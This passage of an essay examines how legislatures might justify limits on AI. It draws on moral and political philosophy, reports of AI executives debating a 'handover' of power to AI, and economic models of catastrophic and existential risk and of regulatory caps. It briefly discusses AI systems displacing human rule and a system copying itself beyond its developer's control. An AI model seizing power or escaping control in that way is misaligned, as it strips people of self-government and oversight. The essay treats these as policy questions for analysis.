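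The torture games show clearly where the two camps differ. Hart justified laws against cruelty to animals by the animals' suffering, but nothing suffers in the games. A legal moralist needs no victim and can argue that it is wrong to take pleasure in cruelty, even if it is simulated. That argument is respectable, and according to *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, well over half the contributors to a 2013 journal issue on the debate thought that Devlin had the stronger case. But Devlin and Moore both treat wrongness as a reason for the law to act that other reasons can outweigh, including privacy, liberty and the side effects of enforcement. Police could not stop people playing a game at home without watching what they do there. A ban on sales avoids most of that intrusion, though it may leave the market to sellers who are willing to break other laws too.

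Devlin also thought the law should be slow to act on any new moral question, because the indignation may fade within a generation, and repealing the law would then look like approval of the conduct. A legislature worried about AI companions could limit them with a law that expires after five years unless renewed. Devlin's advice to wait is poor, however, when the harm would be irreversible.

### Reasons that other citizens can accept

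In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls began from the fact that free people will always disagree about religion and what makes a life good. He argued that when they use state power on fundamental questions, they owe one another reasons that all could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens, which he called public reason. A verse of scripture does not qualify, because unbelievers have no reason to accept it, and neither does a secular creed that only a self-reliant life is worth living.

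The takeover ban passes this test because citizens of every faith and none have reason to want their votes to keep mattering. Supporters of the companion limit could cite manipulative design, but not a belief that only love between humans is real. The torture-game ban is the hardest to justify, because the best argument for it, that enjoying cruelty corrupts the player, relies on an ideal of character that some reasonable citizens reject. Rawls required public reasons only for constitutional essentials and basic justice, and let legislators appeal to wider moral values on matters such as wilderness and museums. Legislators could therefore refuse to subsidise torture games on the ground that they corrupt players, but a ban might restrict free expression and so need public reasons.

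The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) raises the question of religious reasons. Its subject is safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo XIV signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Pope Leo XIII defended workers' claims to a living wage and to form associations. Catholic teaching holds that human beings have dignity because God made them in his image. A legislator who believes this might want to vote to limit AI for that reason.

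Rawls came to think that such a legislator could say so openly. In a 1997 essay, he allowed citizens to argue from their religion at any time, provided that in due course they also gave public reasons sufficient to support the law. He had in mind the American abolitionists and Martin Luther King, whose religious arguments supported equal rights that unbelievers could also endorse. Similarly, a voter can support a minimum wage without relying on the religious argument in *Rerum Novarum*.

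A secular version of the argument from dignity could start from Immanuel Kant's distinction between things, which have a price and can be replaced by something of equal value, and persons, who have dignity and cannot be replaced. People keep that dignity when a machine outperforms them, so those who hold power over them should treat them as able to understand a decision, respond to it and share in making the rules. This supports a right to a human judge and a ban on systems that would rule people without their consent. It gives little support to the ban on torture games, which mistreat no actual person unless they copy someone's likeness. Some religious believers will object that the secular version omits their real reason. Rawls's rule lets them give both reasons, but it requires more of them than of citizens whose reasons are already secular.

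Cultural traditions can supply reasons too. In *The Moral Lighthouse*, Bąk (2025) describes work with Malaysia's National AI Office on *kesejahteraan*, a civic idea of well-being that includes justice and dignity, and Māori principles of guardianship in New Zealand's data policy. Bąk says that religious doctrine should not dictate policy, but rejects any balancing of innovation against regulation because a technology that does not serve human flourishing is not worth pursuing. People disagree about flourishing as deeply as they do about God. A widower who finds comfort in an AI companion may think he is flourishing, and if a legislature refuses to weigh his comfort, it gives him no reason to accept its law.

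### Voting under moral disagreement

Jeremy Waldron objects that people disagree about all these principles too. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999) he points out that citizens who argue in good faith still differ about rights and justice, yet need one common law. He thinks a majority vote among elected representatives is the most respectful way to decide, because it gives each citizen's judgement equal weight. In the town divided over face recognition, the ten wealthy supporters who could outbid everyone else would lose the vote by 990 to ten.

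On this account a legislature may pass any of the three bills. Its authority does not make them wise or just, and the losing side may go on saying that the bills are neither. The losing side is owed a fair hearing, an equal vote and a real chance to repeal the law.

A hostile majority can meet those conditions and still treat a minority badly. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley warns against a form of democracy that tries to discover the majority's true values and pushes everyone else to go along. Liberal norms stop Christians from forcing other people into church, and Masley wants similar restraint over AI. In a 2006 essay, Waldron limits his argument to societies where most people take individual and minority rights seriously. This limit matters for people who have AI companions, because many others find such people pathetic. One check is to ask whether the majority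 would accept a limit of an hour a day on its own solitary pleasures, such as television. If it would not, and cannot point to a relevant difference, it is probably acting on contempt. Courts can also strike down some laws of this kind.

### Deciding what the public wants

Waldron counts citizens' judgements equally but says less about how citizens should form them. Henry Richardson's *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) takes up that question. Richardson argues that people often do not know exactly what they want from a policy until they see what it would involve, so they need to work out their ends together and may change them as they go. He thinks cost-benefit analysis cannot do this because it takes preferences as given and adds them up.

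Suppose a legislature sets out to reduce loneliness. A survey finds that people would pay to feel less lonely, and AI companions provide some relief cheaply. At public hearings, users testify that the chatbots help at night but have replaced their calls to friends. Legislators might then decide that the aim all along was for people to have company that they can rely on and that needs them. They might drop the hourly limit and require companions to encourage contact with other people. They could not have reached this conclusion from the survey, which measured how much people wanted a goal they had not yet thought through.

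Richardson's approach could support any of the three bills, but only if their supporters do more than report their feelings. Backers of the torture-game ban who can say only that the games disgust them are still adding up preferences. Deliberation might narrow the takeover ban. Citizens who want both new medicines and human government could allow AI to design drugs but forbid anyone to build a system that could seize or hold political power.

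Deliberation takes time, but *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that cities already pay for consultation on roads and buildings. It says residents need not set technical parameters but should have power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, while experts work within those limits. The paper accepts that organised interests can capture the process and that local deliberation can reproduce exclusion.

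In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that no demand for legitimacy requires such participation, and that it duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that cause injustice, overlooks moral problems and creates others, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate the call. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply that eight common sceptical arguments rest on misconceptions, though they allow that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

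Himmelreich's objections to participation do not count against a statute, because a legislature is one of the institutions he thinks participation would duplicate. He proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. His argument gives legislators a reason to set the limits on AI themselves and hold an agency accountable for applying them, without convening a citizens' panel for every chatbot. *Power to the People?* (2022) similarly warns that participation exercises run by private bodies cannot replace democratic politics, especially where the law coerces people. A company that consults its users about an AI companion may be doing good market research, but it has no mandate from the public.

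### Self-government as a reason in itself

In November 2026 leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Axios had reported, citing sources familiar with internal discussions, that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought people would and should hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* reports that critics feared this would gradually erode free will. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that if curing cancer meant losing "all agency and control and voice",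 that was "a terrible sales pitch".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured such a surrender. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he said that defenders of autocracy have always promised better or faster decisions. He doubts the promise, but thinks people should refuse to trade away self-determination even if it is true. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI", but distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. According to Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?*, he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

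The Straits Times recalled two of his earlier remarks. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and in late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would be leaders who gave people orders. His distinction between tasks and government may explain the February remark. The prediction is harder to reconcile with his statement, although he may have predicted this without wanting it.

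None of the three executives defended rule by AI, and Amodei gave the fullest argument against it. His argument rests on a non-monetised ground, because it would hold even if an AI government made everyone richer. Philip Pettit similarly argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness depends on the master's will. A population that lived well under an AI system it could not remove would be unfree in the same way. This ground also fits well with Waldron's account. People who disagree about everything else can settle their disputes by voting only while their votes decide something, so they share an interest in keeping that power.

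The argument supports the takeover ban but is irrelevant to torture games. It would apply to AI companions only in special cases, such as if one company's chatbots steered the political opinions of millions of users.

Legislatures already let central banks set interest rates, and they remain in charge because they can change the bank's instructions or take back its powers. A legislature can apply the same test to AI. A minister who lets software decide benefit claims has not given up self-government as long as officials can inspect and overrule its decisions and switch it off. Officials may lose that ability without a vote if the department dismisses every employee who knows how to do the work. A law to protect self-government would therefore need to require departments to keep employees with that knowledge, as well as forbid an open transfer of power.

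A majority might choose rule by AI. Mill discussed the similar case of a man who sells himself into slavery, and argued that the principle of freedom cannot require that anyone be free to give up their freedom. The case for forbidding rule by AI is stronger, because the voters would also be giving away the freedom of their descendants, who have no vote. A ban would bind those descendants too, but they could repeal it.

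A ban can still do permanent harm. In CBS News' *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks*, Amodei opposed a complete ban on superintelligence, one of the proposals then before legislators, partly because the world would never get the medical cures. Patients who die waiting for a cure cannot reverse the decision, and many of them live abroad, where they have no vote on it. This is a good reason to limit the ban to systems that could displace human rule, if developers can separate those from systems that find cures. If they cannot, protecting self-government conflicts directly with saving lives, and legislators cannot use the argument from self-government to decide how many deaths would be too many.

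Amodei's other objection was that authoritarian countries would build the technology anyway. A country that stops alone may lose its self-government to a system built elsewhere, so protecting self-government is a reason to seek an international ban as well as a national one. He suggested "some kind of joint governance" by elected governments, though he doubted that countries would agree to limit the pace of AI. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he would divide decisions about AI's autonomy among governments, society, companies and individuals, depending on the application. That division works for AI companions, which one adult can use and another can avoid. But a company that builds a system able to displace human rule makes the choice for everyone, including people in countries whose legislatures had no chance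 to vote on it.

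## Economic models of catastrophic risk from AI

Banning some AI systems might delay cures, so legislators need a way to compare the losses from a ban with the losses from allowing the systems. Economic models offer one. Economists had already struggled to make such comparisons for climate change, where the worst outcomes can be so bad that they dominate the calculation.

### How an expected loss becomes infinite

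Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved a result that he called the dismal theorem. He began with the usual assumption that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. One standard formula for this is

utility = −1 ÷ consumption

where today's consumption counts as 1. If consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, utility falls from −1 to −10. If consumption falls to a hundredth, utility falls to −100, and there is no lowest value. The benefit of one extra unit of consumption grows even faster, from 1 to 100 to 10,000.

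The average loss can be finite even when possible losses have no limit, if the worst outcomes are improbable enough to offset their size. If future growth follows a bell curve whose width economists know, the probabilities of extreme falls shrink so quickly that those falls add little to the average. In practice, economists have to estimate the width from limited data that include few disasters. Once they allow for the chance that the true curve is wider than their estimate, extreme outcomes become more probable. The resulting distribution has a fat tail, meaning that probabilities shrink more slowly than exponentially as outcomes get worse.

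Weitzman showed that if the probability of a collapse in consumption shrinks too slowly as the collapse gets larger, the average value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. Suppose consumption falls tenfold ten times over in one collapse and twenty times over in another. An extra unit of consumption is worth 10^20 times as much after the second collapse. If the probability shrinks with, for example, the tenth power of the number of tenfold falls, the second collapse is only about 1,000 times less probable. It therefore adds far more to the average than the first, and still larger collapses add even more. Further data make the tail of the distribution thinner, but no finite amount of data makes it thin enough for the average to be finite. Taken literally, the result means that people today should give up almost everything to guarantee people in the future a little consumption.

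Ten successive tenfold falls in consumption would leave each person with a ten-billionth of today's level, and everyone would have starved long before that. Weitzman therefore set a minimum level of consumption at the point where people die. He derived it from a figure like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. The minimum is about a hundredth of today's consumption if that value is 100 times a year's consumption per person, and about a thousandth if it is 1,000 times.

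The floor removes the infinity, but an extra unit of consumption at the floor is worth either 10,000 or a million times what it is worth today, depending on a figure that nobody has measured. Weitzman thought this dependence was the real problem, however economists avoided the infinity. He later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its particulars (Weitzman 2011).

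### Putting a limit on the loss

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, illustrated the problem with assuming that losses can be unlimited. Suppose that deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If utility has no lower bound, society should spend the money however unlikely a collision is, even if the chance is 1 in 10^1,000,000. But real societies accept a tiny chance of catastrophe when eliminating it would be ruinously expensive.

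Nordhaus also pointed out that a fat tail does not by itself produce an infinite loss. The tail must be fat enough, and people averse enough to risk, for the harm to grow faster than its probability falls. He checked this against falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe falls were common, but the average loss would have become infinite only if people were more averse to risk than economists normally find. He also used ice-core records to estimate an upper limit for warming itself.

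Neither check is much help with AI. The record of the past century includes wars, revolutions and collapses in commodity prices, but no case of people losing control to a machine, and AI has no long physical record comparable to ice cores. Nordhaus listed "robotic enslavement" beside asteroids among the possibilities that justify careful attention to extreme events, and he did not claim to have ruled such cases out. He also argued that an outcome affects the choice of policy only if some policy can change its probability or severity, which applies directly to AI laws.

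Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepted that the tail might be fat but limited how much an extra unit of consumption could be worth. The average value of that unit is then finite whatever the shape of the tail, and a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. He compared two distributions that each gave warming about a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The fat-tailed one gave a 4.1 per cent chance of exceeding 10°C, compared with 0.67 per cent for the thin-tailed one, but the thin-tailed one gave more weight to warming of 2 or 3°C. Those moderate harms count for more in the total if an extra unit of consumption stops gaining value once warming reaches, say, 8°C.

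Pindyck's second argument is about budgets. If the world faces twelve possible catastrophes and would pay 10 per cent of its income to prevent any one of them, it must pay less for each, because it can't spend 120 per cent of its income. A legislature worried about AI therefore also has to consider engineered viruses and nuclear terrorism, two of Pindyck's examples. He still thought that if a threat is nearly existential, not wildly improbable and possible to reduce, governments should act without waiting for better models or settling the debate about utility functions.

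These replies make pricing possible again, but they do not establish how large the worst loss is. The answer still depends heavily on the size an analyst assumes.

### From small risks to extinction

The obvious place to look for a figure is the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses it to value the removal of a 1 per cent risk of death:

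1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000 a person

That is more than the $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. Such a payment can still be reasonable, because it protects decades of remaining life and people could spread it over many years. If the danger lies ten to twenty years ahead, Jones estimates that spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year might be appropriate, before accounting for how effective the spending would be.

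The calculation already extrapolates, however, because the $10 million rate comes from studies of risks of perhaps 1 in 10,000. As spending grows, each additional dollar is a larger sacrifice and may reduce risk by less. In Jones's model, a shortcut that ignores both effects implies that society should spend 40 per cent of GDP each year on reducing AI risk, while the full solution gives 15.8 per cent.

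Extinction also differs in kind from the deaths in those studies. A roofer who accepts higher pay for dangerous work expects that if he dies, his children and his town will survive. Economists cannot infer from his wage what he would pay to prevent everyone from dying at once. Even $80 quadrillion, the total for eight billion statistical lives, may therefore leave out much of what people would lose.

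The value of a statistical life is more useful for a law that reduces the risk slightly. If a law cut every American's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, the benefit would be $1,000 a person, or about $340 billion for the country. This change is about the size of the risks in the wage studies, so the exchange rate between money and risk is at least plausible. Such a law could impose very large costs and still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, if an analyst could show that it reduced the risk by that much.

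### How much safety is worth buying

In Jones's full model, people divide their income between consumption and safety. In his main case, they face a single 1 per cent chance of extinction ten years from now. Unlimited spending would halve that risk, and spending one year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. If people care only about their own lives, they do best to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If they also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

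Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including extinction risks anywhere from zero to 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In 65 per cent of runs it was at least 1 per cent, or about $290 billion a year in the United States. In a third of runs it was zero, generally because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Under the main case's other assumptions, a risk of 0.1 per cent is too small to justify any spending.

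For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He adds that few people think the response was the best possible.

The model's weakest assumption is how much safety spending reduces the danger. Nobody has data on what spending a year's GDP would achieve, so Jones chose a wide range of values. His model also concerns money spent on safety while AI development continues. It supports a legal limit only if the limit reduces the danger at least as much per dollar, counting the lost products and discoveries as a cost. Still, the model shows that a government can justify very costly precautions in money terms, without appealing to dignity or to people not yet born.

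Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion by combining AI with other dangers. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over a century, which are 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 17 per cent chance of such a catastrophe within the century, or about 1.85 per cent in a decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, out of a population of up to nine billion. An average American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is therefore about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

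Ord's figure for AI makes up more than half of that total, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three. A survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, cited by Jones, gave median estimates of 5 or 10 per cent for existential risk, depending on the wording of the question. The answers show widespread concern among specialists, but they have no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate a frequency from.

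Shulman and Thornley prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis to an argument popular among longtermists, who care especially about humanity's distant future. On that argument, losing all future generations would be such an overwhelming moral loss that a government should demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minute reductions in the risk of extinction. Most voters would reject that. Basing policy on what living people would pay limits those sacrifices, and Shulman and Thornley think it would reduce existential risk by almost as much. It would do less for projects such as refuges to help civilisation recover, which mainly benefit people in the far future. They argue that governments should fund those projects to the extent that present voters are willing to pay for them.

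### Growth, cures and the cost of delay

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers whether AI is worth developing despite the danger, a question that comes before how much to spend on safety. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. If AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction with each year of use, the risk from another year of AI is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption (1% × 6). Growth adds 10 per cent, so the extra year is worth the risk.

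As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, because the loss then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable to them.

| How quickly extra income loses value | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
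|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the expected loss from another year is equivalent to 12 per cent of consumption, while the gain is only 10 per cent. People should then stop at once, whichever row of the table describes them. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. A difference of one percentage point, far smaller than the disagreement among experts, can change the result from forty years of rapid growth to an immediate halt.

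In the lower rows, extra income loses value so quickly that even if AI made consumption infinite, people would gain only a limited amount, which can't justify a large chance of extinction. The model also implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because they gain more from growth. A limit that suits a wealthy country might therefore seem too strict in a poor one.

The acceptable risk is higher if AI also improves medicine. An extra decade of life does not lose its value the way an extra million dollars does, and it is the same kind of good that extinction would take away. Jones finds that an extinction risk of about 25 per cent could be worth accepting if AI halved death rates.

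The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Everyone now alive will eventually die, and a superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths, so Bostrom counts the lives lost while people wait for it. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

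About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, delaying it by a year would save lives on balance only if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Early in development, a year of safety research might easily do that. Once most of the useful research is complete, further delay might cause more deaths than it prevents.

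Bostrom's calculation depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would end most disease and ageing. If it prevented only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would need to lower the risk by just 0.075 percentage points to be worthwhile. The calculation also considers only people who already exist. Someone who counts the generations that extinction would prevent will usually favour a much longer delay. Patients also normally decide for themselves whether to have risky surgery, whereas a developer that releases a superintelligence decides for everyone.

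### Taxes, trials and speed limits

Legislators who think some AI is worth having must still decide how fast companies may introduce it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that makes many industries more productive but might turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, and an industry that has adopted the technology may find it hard to give up. In their model, it is therefore best to adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage grows with the technology's power, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because committing to it too early could do more harm. Businesses adopt the technology too quickly when other people bear part of the damage.

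The usual economic remedy for harm to others is a tax equal to the harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show why this may fail for AI. Suppose the public expects a new model to do $10 billion of damage, while its developer expects $1 billion of damage and $3 billion of profit. A law making the developer pay for whatever damage occurs will not stop the release, because the developer still expects to profit after paying. The regulator can't correct for this optimism without knowing what the developer believes. The tax would also fail after a true catastrophe, because the company could not pay it and everyone who could collect it might be dead.

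Guerreiro and colleagues recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow release or require a trial with a set number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to permit full release or withdraw the system. Regulators already treat some financial products and self-driving cars this way. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that withdrawal ends the harm, which is reasonable for a chatbot that spreads false rumours but not for a system that has helped someone make a virus or copied itself beyond its developer's control.

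*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) treats each increase in a technology's use as permanent. In the model, people learn about the technology both by using it more widely and by waiting. Wider use may lock in a dangerous technology, and waiting delays the benefits of a safe one. The regulator does not know what the company has learned or exactly how much the company would gain at others' expense.

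Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the company may scale up in each period and revising the cap as new information arrives. The regulator could set the cap at the pace it would choose if it ran the project itself. The cap restrains a company that is too optimistic or too eager for profit, but still lets one that learns privately of a danger go more slowly, which benefits society. In the version of the model with a limited set of possible scales, this revisable cap is also the only policy with the best guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. A tax might give the company an incentive to stop before the cap, even when going further would be safe and useful.

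This result gives legislators an economic argument for a hard cap instead of a charge. However, the guarantee allows only for the regulator's ignorance about the company. To calculate the cap, the regulator still needs a starting probability that the technology is dangerous and an estimate of society's gains and losses at each scale. Without those figures, a legislature could choose the cap by judgement, but the theorem would not show that it had chosen the right one.

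### Catastrophes missing from the list

Analysts have to describe a catastrophe before they can estimate its probability, even roughly. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts of frontier AI cannot yet list the catastrophes that might happen. They contrast AI with a new drug that might damage the liver. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so regulators mainly have to find out how often the drug causes it. For a biological weapon designed with AI, analysts do not know what the weapon would be, how an attacker would use it or how many people it would kill. There may also be harms that no one has thought of.

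The models of Jones and of Shulman and Thornley partly avoid this difficulty by treating every route to extinction as a single event, so an analyst can estimate the probability of extinction without describing how it would happen. But the estimate is hard to check when nobody has set out the routes, and it does not show which law would block them. It also leaves out disasters short of extinction, such as a long failure of electricity and banking.

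Carpenter and colleagues propose deliberately lengthening the list of possible catastrophes. One team would write detailed scenarios, and a separate team of insurance analysts would estimate the probability and cost of each. The two teams would repeat the exercise regularly. A US terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. In its 2024 request for data, it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack had happened, but insurers could still work out how many insured buildings and employees lay in its path.

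In the mathematical version of the proposal, estimates that include imagined disasters are generally more accurate than estimates that use only past ones. Writing out a scenario can also reduce alarm, because a vague fear may look much less likely once someone has to explain each step. The insurers' probabilities would still be judgements, and nobody would know how many possible disasters were missing from the list. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove this ignorance about what is missing.

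### Deciding without probabilities

Some decision rules do not use probabilities. The best known is maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of releasing a model is extinction and the worst result of delaying it is a year without better medicines, maximin favours delay.

Maximin can lead to foolish choices. Someone following it would have to refuse a gamble with unknown odds that could win a million dollars or lose a hundred. Maximin also can't rank options that share the same worst outcome. If a country bans a dangerous system and a rival may build it anyway, extinction is possible with or without the ban. Legislators then have to judge how much the ban lowers the chance of extinction, even though maximin was supposed to let them decide without making that judgement.

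The usual form of the precautionary principle gives only a reason to act before the science is certain. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment applies it to "cost-effective measures", so governments that follow the declaration must still consider cost. Stronger versions of the principle require anyone who wants to start a risky activity to prove first that it is safe.

Cass Sunstein, who with Posner defended putting a price on moral objections, attacked strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Regulation creates risks too, so a principle that forbids any serious risk forbids both the activity and its regulation. A ban on an AI system might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also prevent a cure. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. With AI, people may pay more attention to a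 film about a machine uprising than to patients who die of a disease that a machine would have cured.

Sunstein still supports some precaution. According to Carpenter and colleagues, he argued in 2023 that regulators must allow for cases in which they cannot assign probabilities. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he gave a limited defence of maximin for such cases, arguing that it makes sense when the worst outcome is catastrophic and avoiding it does not require people to give up too much.

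Economists can object that people always have some idea of the odds, even if they cannot defend an exact figure. Weitzman added that unknown probabilities may not need a special rule, because an ordinary expected-utility calculation already gives great weight to catastrophes with uncertain probabilities. But that weight depends on the floor he could not measure, so his approach may give a legislator a wide range of answers.

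Sunstein's conditions are easier to apply because legislators need to estimate what people would give up under a law, but do not need to put a price on extinction. A law requiring developers to test for several weeks before release whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would delay the model's benefits only briefly. It easily meets the conditions if the tests can detect the danger. A permanent ban on superintelligence is much harder to defend, because Bostrom may be right about how many lives would be lost under it.

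## Experiments on what people will pay to avoid moral and social harm

Legislators can survey people about how much they would give up to avoid a harm. Economists have used such surveys, a method called contingent valuation, for decades, mostly to value wildlife and wild places that have no market price. Their experience helps show whether a survey could put a value on dignity, trust or self-government.

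### Paying to save birds

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Most Americans would never visit that coast, so economists couldn't use their spending to measure how much they minded the spill. Exxon expected the authorities to use a survey when they claimed damages, and it hired researchers at the Research Triangle Institute to test the method.

*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey of 1,205 people at two shopping malls in Georgia. The shoppers read about migratory waterfowl that were dying in ponds of waste oil. They then stated the most their households would pay, through higher prices, for wire nets to cover the ponds. Each shopper received one of three versions at random, in which the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

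| Birds saved | Usable answers | Average payment | Median payment | Average payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups. An official who used the first group's answers to value a single bird would get a figure about 90 times the one from the last group's answers.

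Exxon had an obvious interest in this result, though a member of the team later wrote that the company did not influence the design. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair, even though mall shoppers do not represent the country. The economist Michael Hanemann made a better objection in 1994, which was that the questionnaire also told people that even 200,000 birds were only about 2 per cent of the population, so they could reasonably have treated all three losses as small.

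People may also value the first birds saved more than later ones, as *The Case for Diminishing Marginal Existence Values* proposes. Someone who mainly wants a species to survive might care little about extra birds once the species is safe. But this would explain the averages only if a household valued the first 2,000 birds at $80 and the next 198,000 at only $8.

Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch offered a different explanation in *Valuing Public Goods: The Purchase of Moral Satisfaction* (1992). They telephoned residents of the Vancouver area and asked some what they would pay for better equipment and trained staff for disaster rescues. The median answer was $25. Other residents first named a sum for environmental services in general, then said how much of it should go to disaster preparation, and then how much of that should go to rescue. Their median for rescue was $1.

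Kahneman and Knetsch also asked a separate group how much satisfaction they would get from contributing to various causes. Because those ratings predicted which causes other people would pay most for, Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that respondents were paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which may be much the same whether it saves 2,000 birds or 200,000. The correlation does not prove this, because people might get the most satisfaction from contributing where they think the need is greatest. If Kahneman and Knetsch are right, though, these surveys measure the pleasure of helping rather than the loss to observers that Posner and Sunstein want agencies to count.

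A quarter of the shoppers in Georgia gave no usable price. About 17 per cent did not give a number, and another 8 per cent wrote zero for reasons that suggested they rejected the exercise, such as that the oil companies should pay for the nets. Desvousges and colleagues left these answers out, which is normal practice, since a person who writes zero in protest may care a great deal about birds. But the average then comes only from people who accept that they should pay. A survey about AI could lose many of the strongest objectors in the same way, such as defendants who think they have a right to a human judge and refuse to say what they would pay for one. Not all missing answers are moral objections, though, as some shoppers could not work out an amount.

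### The dispute over better surveys

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration asked an expert panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether courts should trust such surveys. In 1993 the panel concluded that a careful survey could produce estimates reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point in assessing damages. It recommended interviewing people in person, reminding them what else they could buy with the money, and asking them to vote for or against a programme at a stated cost. It considered a survey unreliable if people's answers did not vary enough with the size of the damage.

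Richard Carson, an economist who led Alaska's survey on the Exxon Valdez spill, defended the method in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*. Critics had said that, apart from studies by Exxon's researchers and Kahneman, few surveys asked separate groups to value different amounts of a good. Carson counted more than 30 such tests, and in most of them people offered more money for more of the good. He accepted that a survey can produce answers like those in Georgia, but attributed them mainly to vague questions and poor design.

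Jerry Hausman, another economist, disagreed in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012). He argued that respondents often invent their answers during the interview, that they promise money they would not pay, and that a survey can pass Carson's kind of test with amounts that make no sense. For example, if people would pay $30 to protect one lake and then another $20 for a second, they should pay $50 for both. An answer of $31 would pass a test that required only a higher payment for more lakes. Hausman thought governments would do better to rely on experts.

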